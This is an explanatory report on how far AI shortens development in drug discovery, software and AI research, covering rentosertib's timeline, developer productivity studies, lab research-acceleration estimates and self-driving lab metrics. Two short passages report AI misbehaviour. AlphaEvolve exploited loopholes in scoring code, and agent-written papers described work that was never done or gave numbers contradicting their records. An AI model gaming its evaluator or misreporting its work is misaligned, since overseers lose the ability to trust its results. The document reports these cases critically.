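Finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years, whereas A-Lab could heat and measure a powder within about a day. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, and to design the molecule. The company reports that this took 18 months. The drug entered its final stage of trials in September 2026, and the earliest planned approval date is in 2030.

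### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, often a protein, that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on it, using a version of the design loop called the design-make-test-analyse cycle. They test each batch of molecules on proteins, cells and animals. A molecule that binds tightly to its target can still fail because it doesn't dissolve, breaks down too quickly or disturbs other proteins. When one molecule does well enough on every test, the company names it the preclinical candidate and starts the safety studies that regulators require before anyone takes it.

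Phase I trials test a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in patients. Phase III trials check whether the benefit persists in more patients over a longer time. A regulator then reviews all the evidence. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part. About 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter Phase I win approval.

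### How AI chose the target and designed the molecule

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The two main drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the disease but don't reverse it.

Insilico searched for a new target with PandaOmics, software that ranks genes by how likely they are to be useful targets. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) explain in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it combines measurements of patients' tissue with maps of protein interactions and text from papers, grants and trials. To check the method, they trained models on data from before a cutoff date and tested whether these predicted the targets that drug companies took up later.

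For fibrosis, the team limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that control other proteins, and filtered the results for novelty and for suitability as drug targets. Within these limits, the AI ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, so the Phase III trial's lead investigator goes too far in saying that it had never been linked to fibrosis. The new idea was to treat IPF by blocking TNIK.

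A second program, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models at once to design molecules that would fit a pocket in TNIK. The models shared their best structures and scores as they worked. The team selected from these designs, and the first rounds produced molecules that bound tightly to TNIK. However, these molecules broke down quickly in liver preparations, barely dissolved, and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Further rounds corrected these faults and led to rentosertib. NVIDIA's *Quicker Cures* puts the number of molecules made at about 80.

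This was a revision after failed physical tests, but Ren and colleagues do not separate the software's part from the chemists', so it is unclear whether the AI diagnosed the failures or people did and then gave it new instructions.

In mice with scarred lungs, the lowest dose of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than half, and higher doses reduced it by more than three-quarters. Because mice are only models of patients, these results are predictions of how the drug would work in people, much like a simulator's output.

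### The 18-month and 30-month claims

Ren and colleagues count roughly 18 months from target discovery to preclinical candidate. Insilico announced the work in February 2021 and put its cost at about $2 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*. If the 18 months ended then, they began in about August 2019. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the 18 months presumably include the search for the target.

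*AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the project, puts the start of clinical testing 30 months after it began, which would be about February 2022. Fierce Biotech puts the first human trials in 2021. The difference may come from a Phase 0 study, in which healthy people received 100 micrograms of the drug, far too little to treat anyone. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers followed, and the side effects were mostly mild.

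### The Phase 2a trial

The next trial, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, enrolled 71 IPF patients at 22 sites in China. The investigators randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The main aim was to test safety. A secondary measure was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

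| | Placebo | 60 mg once a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 17 | 18 |
| Average change in lung capacity | −20.3 ml | +98.4 ml |
| 95% confidence interval | −116.1 to 75.6 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |
| Patients who completed treatment | 88% | 67% |

The averages differ by about 119 ml. Combining the two intervals gives a rough 95 percent interval for the difference of −10 to 250 ml, which includes zero, so the difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Individual measurements also varied a lot. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment.

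The published comparison also highlights the best result from three dosing schedules. Insilico says the benefit rose with the dose, which would make luck a less likely explanation. But two of the groups took the same daily total, one as a single 60 mg dose and the other as two 30 mg doses, so the trial compared only two daily amounts of the drug.

Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, according to Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. Serious treatment-related side effects were uncommon and occurred at similar rates in all groups. A third of the high-dose group did not finish, and if those patients were also losing lung function, the average gain could look too large. The investigators list the small groups, short follow-up and patients' similar backgrounds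 as limitations.

These results justify a larger trial, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first Phase III patient. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, and its main measure is how quickly lung capacity declines. All 47 centres are in China, so the trial will not show how well the drug works elsewhere. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a separate Phase 2a trial planned for 60 patients in the United States.

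### Eleven years, month by month

Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's schedule up to approval. Together with the earlier dates, it produces this timeline:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Preparing for human trials | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 |
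| Phase I and preparing for Phase 2a | February 2022 to June 2023 | 16 |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Analysis and preparing for Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase III recruitment | September 2026 to November 2028 (planned) | 26 |
| Last patient's treatment, then analysis | November 2028 to December 2029 (planned) | 13 |
| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 |
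| Total | | 133 |

The discovery stage, where Insilico's AI did most of its work, takes 14 percent of the total. Recruiting, treating and observing patients in Phases 2a and III takes 40 percent. The rest is mostly safety studies, Phase I, analysis, preparation and regulatory review.

Halving the 18-month discovery stage would save nine months and cut the total from 133 months to 124, or by about 7 percent. The saving is small, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the other stages would take as long as before. Zhavoronkov told reporters that after the candidate stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Comparing rentosertib with conventional discovery gives a fairer measure of what AI has already saved. Insilico says conventional discovery takes two and a half to four years, which would have brought the project to 145 to 163 months, so the 18-month discovery stage shortened it by 8 to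 18 percent.

Parts of the clinical stage could go faster. Treatment in the new trial lasts a year for each patient, but recruitment is planned to take 26 months. In Phase 2a, 22 sites recruited 71 patients in nine months, or about 0.36 patients per site per month. At that rate, the new trial's 47 centres would recruit 320 patients in about 19 months, although patients may be slower to join a trial that could keep them on a placebo for a year. The seven months saved would be almost as much as halving the discovery stage would save. The 25 months between the two trials might also be shortened, and AI could help with the analysis and paperwork.

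### Insilico's other programmes

Rentosertib was not unusually fast for Insilico. Fierce Biotech reports that the company needed an average of about 13 months and 70 molecules to reach each of its 22 preclinical candidates from 2021 to 2024, and that the fastest took nine months. Insilico had named 31 candidates by 2026, and 13 of its programmes had clearance for human trials by April of that year, according to *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026).

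Such consistency makes it unlikely that rentosertib's speed was a fluke, but these averages cover only programmes that produced a candidate, so they leave out any time Insilico spent on searches it abandoned. The baseline of two and a half to four years is an industry range, and the company did not match its programmes with conventional ones of similar difficulty. Each company also sets its own standard for a candidate, so one with a lower standard would look faster.

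Insilico reports that every candidate has advanced to the studies needed for human trials, except those it dropped for strategic reasons. That exception makes the success rate hard to interpret, because a company might call a disappointing molecule a poor strategic fit.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The best-known count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who examined 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives their results:

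| | Successes | Rate | Rough 95% interval | Usual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | About 40% |

The Phase I difference looks real, while the Phase II result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs being much better or much worse than others. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for this pattern. Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which design software can learn to predict. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers may have misunderstood.

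But the count includes existing drugs for which AI found a new use, and these may already have a good safety record. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with a conventional one for a similar target and disease.

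Whether an AI-designed drug counts as a success also depends on how success is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that one such drug, DSP-1181, had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but that its developers stopped work on it before Phase II.

In a newer analysis, the health data company IQVIA (2026) also found that AI-enabled drugs succeed in Phase II about as often as comparable drugs. IQVIA checked that AI was involved in each programme, which makes the sample more reliable but keeps it small. Too few of these drugs have gone through Phase III for a useful comparison. According to *From Algorithms to Assets*, no AI-discovered drug has yet won approval.

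### Saving time through fewer failures

Most of the effort in drug development goes into drugs that fail, so better molecules and targets could save more time than faster design. Suppose half of all candidates pass Phase I, 40 percent of those pass Phase II, and half of the remainder win approval. One in ten candidates then succeeds. If each stage takes as long as it does for rentosertib, every attempt takes 46 months to get through Phase I. Half continue for another 39 months, and a fifth for 48 months after that:

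average time per attempt = 46 + 0.5 × 39 + 0.2 × 48 ≈ 75 months

At ten attempts per approval, each approved drug costs about 750 months of programme time. The same calculation shows the effect of different improvements:

| Improvement | Programme time per approved drug | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 751 months | |
| Discovery takes 9 months instead of 18 | 661 months | 12% |
| 87.5% pass Phase I instead of 50% | 554 months | 26% |
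| 60% pass Phase II instead of 40% | 533 months | 29% |

Either reduction in failures saves more than twice as much as halving the discovery stage. Companies run many programmes at once, so fewer failures would mostly mean more approved drugs for the same effort. The successful drug would still take 133 months, but patients could get a working treatment years sooner if fewer failures came before it.

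Jayatunga and colleagues estimate that AI could raise the overall chance of success from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans*. With Phase II success unchanged, nearly all of that gain has to come from Phase I. It could disappear if the extra molecules that pass Phase I are safe but aimed at the wrong targets, because they would then fail in Phase II, after more time and money had been spent. In the example above, if 87.5 percent passed Phase I but still only one in ten won approval, programme time would rise to almost 900 months per drug. Phase II success would then be about 23 percent, and ten results are too few to rule that out.

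Rentosertib is a useful test of whether AI can choose better targets, because no approved IPF drug works by blocking TNIK. Several other IPF drugs have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade. Insilico expects its first Phase III results in December 2029.

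## Software and AI research: when every test runs on a computer

If AI can shorten development in any field, it should do so in software, where a programmer can often test a change in minutes. Rentosertib's Phase III trial, by comparison, will follow each patient for a year. Software tests also run on the product itself, and a computer can run thousands of them at once.

AI research has most of the same advantages, because a trained model is also software. The main exception is the largest training runs, which take weeks or months. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first, and those results do not always carry over to large ones.

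### AlphaEvolve's automatic evaluator

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It is an evolutionary search, like the one that produced the ST5 antenna, but language models propose the changes after reading some of the best versions so far. People supply a working initial program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new version.

Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's programs, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken only about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve needed days to tune such code, which used to take experts weeks.

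AlphaEvolve proposes, tests and revises without help, but people choose the problem and write the evaluator. A careless evaluator gives misleading results, much as A-Lab's X-ray analysis did. When Terence Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

Other researchers have since applied the same approach to AI training. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically tests language models' ideas and uses the results to generate new ones. It found a method for the later stage of training that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for a standard method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar results, including agents that beat a human baseline at training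 a small language model quickly.

Even when tests are easy to run, a loop cannot do all its work in parallel. In *Frontier-Eng*'s experiments on engineering tasks, running several searches at once produced more variety, but when the number of tests was fixed, long chains of revisions were still important for the hardest improvements.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Most programming has no single score, so it is harder to tell how much AI helps. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

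METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer AI tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically significant. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The original trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and wording, and partly because METR's own research had shown how badly people answer such questions.

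### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This controls for lasting differences between developers and for changes that affected the whole company. The design is weaker than a randomised trial because developers chose when to start.

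Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but AI may not explain all of that increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the benefit because it grew as developers gained experience.

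The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed did not rise. However, the gain was concentrated in newer projects, where AI raised output by an estimated 44 percent. In projects from before 2022, the estimated increase was 12 percent, which could be due to chance.

The extra code had to be reviewed, and the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers filled much of the gap.

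Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 22 percent longer from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merging or closing than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They may have been harder changes, so AI did not necessarily cause the delay. But the company got more changes per month without finishing each one sooner, so reporting only monthly output can give a misleading impression of how long each change takes.

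### Far fewer releases than code changes

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens after review. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the earlier year made it less likely that the comparison developers were already using AI privately.

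The effect shrank at almost every step towards a finished product:

| Measure | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a version that developers package for people to use. Comparing 180 percent more commits with 30 percent more releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone on assigned tasks. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no release effect for those agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases.

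Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. This roughly corresponds to a b of 0.75 in Benjamin Jones's formula for research bottlenecks, a tighter bottleneck than the 0.5 in his main example.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. The researchers found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where finding an audience is less of a problem.

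### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

AI companies have published figures on their own research. The November report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

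The rate depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from the iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
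| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

A success rate is not a speed-up. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again if the attempt is wrong. At a success rate of 46 percent, the average time is:

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

The researcher is then about 1.4 times as fast. The speed-up would be about 2.7 times at 79 percent and only 1.1 times at 25 percent. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating at the 46 percent rate would waste time. Checking can be slow because work that looks complete sometimes needs substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

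Use of agents also rose 11-fold between May and October, from half an eight-hour workday per researcher each day to 5.7 workdays. Since August 2025, OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI capability. That is only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The newest agents may not have affected the index yet, but OpenAI also cautioned in its September report that overall progress was probably slower than the growth in activity.

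People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

### Anthropic's doubled rate of progress

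The strongest evidence that AI is shortening AI development comes from Anthropic. For 11 weeks, until late October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

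METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

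In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that research output does not grow in proportion to the amount of code when other work is the bottleneck.

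Both figures could be right. By Amdahl's law, doing 45 percent of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole 1.7 times as fast. But given how wrong the developers in METR's trial were, the employees may have overestimated.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the acceleration could increase as AI takes over more of the research.

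### Research without a clear score

A high score on Epoch AI's capability index does not guarantee good work. *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research that no program can score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

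The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human graders later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents spent less than half of their model budget.

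The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also a very small sample, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on one of them failed in similar ways. The result is more convincing because *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports something similar in other sciences. Researchers at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition.

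Dishonest reporting was a larger problem there. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their own runs, but judging a paper properly still requires checking the underlying records, which adds to the human work that faster writing creates.

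### Fast progress and rejected papers

Anthropic's rate of progress could double even if agents cannot write a good research paper alone. People there mainly use AI as an assistant, so they can choose the question, reject a bad experiment and give the agent its next well-defined task. Kirgis and colleagues asked their agents to do all of this themselves. They also note that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving known scores, progress could accelerate a great deal before agents learn to choose good questions.

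Some of the difference may also come from the models, since newer ones might do better on the same questions. METR's data included unreleased models from as late as October, while the papers came from a public model available by the summer.

A clear score helps but is not always enough. OpenAI can measure the correctness and speed of code that runs models for users, yet agents completed only a quarter of the tasks involving that code. The small gains in older projects at He and colleagues' company suggest that agents may struggle because they have to understand a lot of history before they can safely change a large existing system.

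### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

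Readers therefore cannot check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. A few clever ideas or better training data could also raise the scores, and separating their effects from AI's help requires the internal record of who did what. *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its view several times during the investigation.

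Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models.

The rate of improvement is easier to verify. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times the old rate. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. If Anthropic releases them, anyone can test them and recalculate the trend, but those tests would not measure how much of the development work AI did.

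## How to measure a shorter cycle and test for a complete loop

Self-driving labs, where software chooses the experiments and machines run them, have the best-developed measures of speed because researchers can count the experiments needed to reach a result. But a project can need far fewer experiments and still finish only slightly sooner.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Suppose a company wants a stronger glue. In one search, an AI model uses the results so far to choose each new recipe. In the baseline search, a computer picks recipes at random. The AI-guided search reaches a strength of 20 megapascals on its 15th recipe and the random search on its 90th. The acceleration factor for this target is the ratio of the two numbers:

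acceleration factor = 90 / 15 = 6

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments. If the random search's best glue after 15 recipes holds 16 megapascals, then:

enhancement factor = 20 / 16 = 1.25

The acceleration factor depends on the target. If the company needs only 16 megapascals and the AI-guided search gets there on its fifth recipe, the factor falls to 15 / 5 = 3. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists two acceleration factors for a single study of impact-absorbing structures. The factor was 18 when the target was the best structure in the baseline's grid of 600 designs, and 56 when the target was the AI-guided search's own best structure. The enhancement factor was only 1.2, so the AI-guided search found a tough structure much sooner without finding a much tougher one.

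The enhancement factor also depends on the measurement scale. If an AI-guided search finds a plastic that melts at 300 °C and the baseline finds one that melts at 250 °C, the factor is 1.2. In kelvins, these temperatures are 573 and 523, and the factor is 1.1. Partly for this reason, Adesiji and colleagues consider the acceleration factor more useful for comparing methods.

In the reviewed studies, the enhancement factor peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments for each adjustable value, then declined because a random search eventually catches up. For a recipe with 20 ingredients, the peak would come after 200 to 400 experiments. If Ginkgo's protein recipes followed this pattern, careful selection would have mattered most near the start of a search that covered more than 28,000 recipes.

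### What the published factors leave out

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving labs, but only about 40 percent measured performance against a baseline. Their review covers 63 such comparisons from 42 studies, with acceleration factors ranging from 1.3 to 100 and a median of 6.

The usual baseline was random sampling, which is easy to repeat, but chemists normally use some knowledge of chemistry to choose experiments. Only two of the 33 acceleration factors listed in the review involve people. One comes from a simulated search for the best temperature, in which an algorithm needed 10 trials and experts needed 13 or 14, a factor of 1.3. The other comes from work on battery electrolytes, where random search was itself 1.3 times as fast as a person, so random sampling is not always an easy baseline to beat.

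A larger comparison with people shows that the number of experiments can determine whether people or a program do better. Fifty expert chemists and an optimisation program tried to raise the yield of the same reaction, using results that a laboratory had already measured. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 percent higher than the program's. By the 15th, the program was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A laboratory that can run only five experiments might therefore do better with a chemist.

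Most of the comparisons used no new experiments. Of the 33 factors, 19 come from replaying old data and seven from computer models. Replays avoid the expense of new experiments, but in a replay an algorithm can choose only experiments that somebody has already done.

Researchers also often leave the experiments they needed to set up the search out of their counts. A laboratory called Smart Dope, which makes light-emitting nanocrystals, ran 150 experiments spread evenly across the possible recipes and used the results to train its algorithm. The algorithm then took four rounds to find a better recipe than any of the 150. The review gives an acceleration factor of 37.5, which is 150 divided by 4. But the search needed the first 150 experiments too, so the whole project took at least 154. Leaving out the first 150 is reasonable only if the laboratory can reuse the data for later searches.

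### From fewer experiments to less time

Suppose a project takes 50 weeks and experiments fill ten of them. An acceleration factor of 6 cuts those ten weeks to about 1.7, if each experiment takes as long as before. The project then takes 41.7 weeks:

1 / (0.8 + 0.2 / 6) = 1.2

As Amdahl's law predicts, the whole project is only 1.2 times as fast.

Fewer experiments can also take longer. Suppose the glue company has a machine that can test 90 recipes at once, and each run takes a day. The random search finishes in one day. The AI-guided search takes 15 days if it waits for each result before choosing the next recipe, yet its acceleration factor is still 6 because it tests 15 recipes instead of 90. A fair comparison would let both searches use the machine's full capacity and report both the days taken and the recipes tested.

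Volk and Abolhasani propose that every self-driving lab report seven things: its degree of autonomy, how long it can run, how fast it works, how repeatable its results are, how much material it uses, which experiments it can do, and how efficiently its algorithm searches. They want laboratories to report theoretical and demonstrated performance separately. One of their own systems could make more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but made about 100 with the slower reactions they were studying.

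They also recommend alternating repeats of an experiment with other conditions, since consecutive repeats can give a misleading estimate of precision. Of 17 studies they examined, 65 percent did not compare their algorithm with another, and 71 percent gave no figures for precision. Their seven measures do not include calendar time from a requirement to an accepted result. A claim about shorter development also needs that measure, with a stated start and finish, since Jalapeño's development took from nine to 42 months depending on which start and finish are used.

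### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have adapted the autonomy levels used for self-driving cars to laboratories. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) uses levels 0 to 5. At level 3, a machine runs several cycles of designing, building and testing and involves people only when something unusual happens or a batch is finished. At level 5, people only set goals and receive results.

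Published scales of autonomy place the same machines at different levels. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, put A-Lab at level 4 and write that no laboratory has reached level 5. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, uses A-Lab as the example of level 5 and describes it as working without human supervision. That description is hard to reconcile with the manual analysis A-Lab's team did when the automatic fits were poor. Tobias and Wahab put a mobile robot that searched for catalysts in a chemistry laboratory at level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at level 4.

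A single number is a problem partly because it combines several abilities. Tobias and Wahab prefer a scale that rates software and hardware separately. An AI model that designs every experiment for people to carry out by hand would then score high on software and zero on hardware.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) separates autonomy from capability and reliability, as Li and colleagues do. Beal and Rogers write that the most autonomous laboratories of 2020 were fragile, worked on a narrow range of problems and needed a lot of preparation. A log of what people did would be more informative than an autonomy level, because readers could apply whichever scale they liked to it.

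### Comparing whole projects

To find out whether AI shortens development, a company has to estimate how long its projects would have taken without AI. The simplest method is to compare projects from before and after the company adopted AI. If a pump maker's projects took 80 weeks last year and 60 this year, AI may have helped, but a second test rig or more experienced staff may have helped too.

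Matching each AI project with a similar one that did not use AI removes some of these differences. For example, both projects could design pumps of the same size in the same year, with equally experienced teams. But managers may give the AI tool to their most enthusiastic team or try it on a project they expect to go well, and the company's records may not show this.

With staggered adoption, a company gives the tool to a few teams at a time and compares them with the teams still waiting. A new test rig that helps everyone affects both groups, so its effect isn't mistaken for the tool's. The comparison is most convincing if the company sets the order by lottery, because teams that volunteer to go first may already be improving faster. It is less reliable if the waiting teams borrow ideas from teams that have the tool.

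In a randomised trial, chance determines which projects use AI. On average, this balances the groups, even on factors nobody measured, such as enthusiasm. The trial also avoids relying on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial with programmers.

The difficulty is the number of projects. Development times vary widely, and a few projects run very late, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a typical pump takes 80 weeks, about two-thirds of pumps will then take between 49 and 132 weeks. The number of projects needed in each group to detect a 30 percent reduction is:

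n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / (ln 0.7)² ≈ 31

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real reduction of this size. Smaller savings need far more projects:

| True reduction in project time | Projects needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 9 |
| 30% | 31 |
| 17% (1.2 times as fast) | 119 |
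| 10% | 354 |

Hardly any chip or drug maker could run such a trial. At $400 million for each leading-edge chip, 62 projects would cost about $25 billion. A drug company would wait more than a decade for the results, and by then the AI tools in the trial would be long out of date. Roughly nine in ten of its drugs would also fail in clinical trials and never have a finish date. If AI led the company to abandon difficult projects sooner, the remaining AI projects would look fast because they were easier, so comparing only the successful drugs would be misleading. Few companies would agree to develop half their products without a tool that their competitors use.

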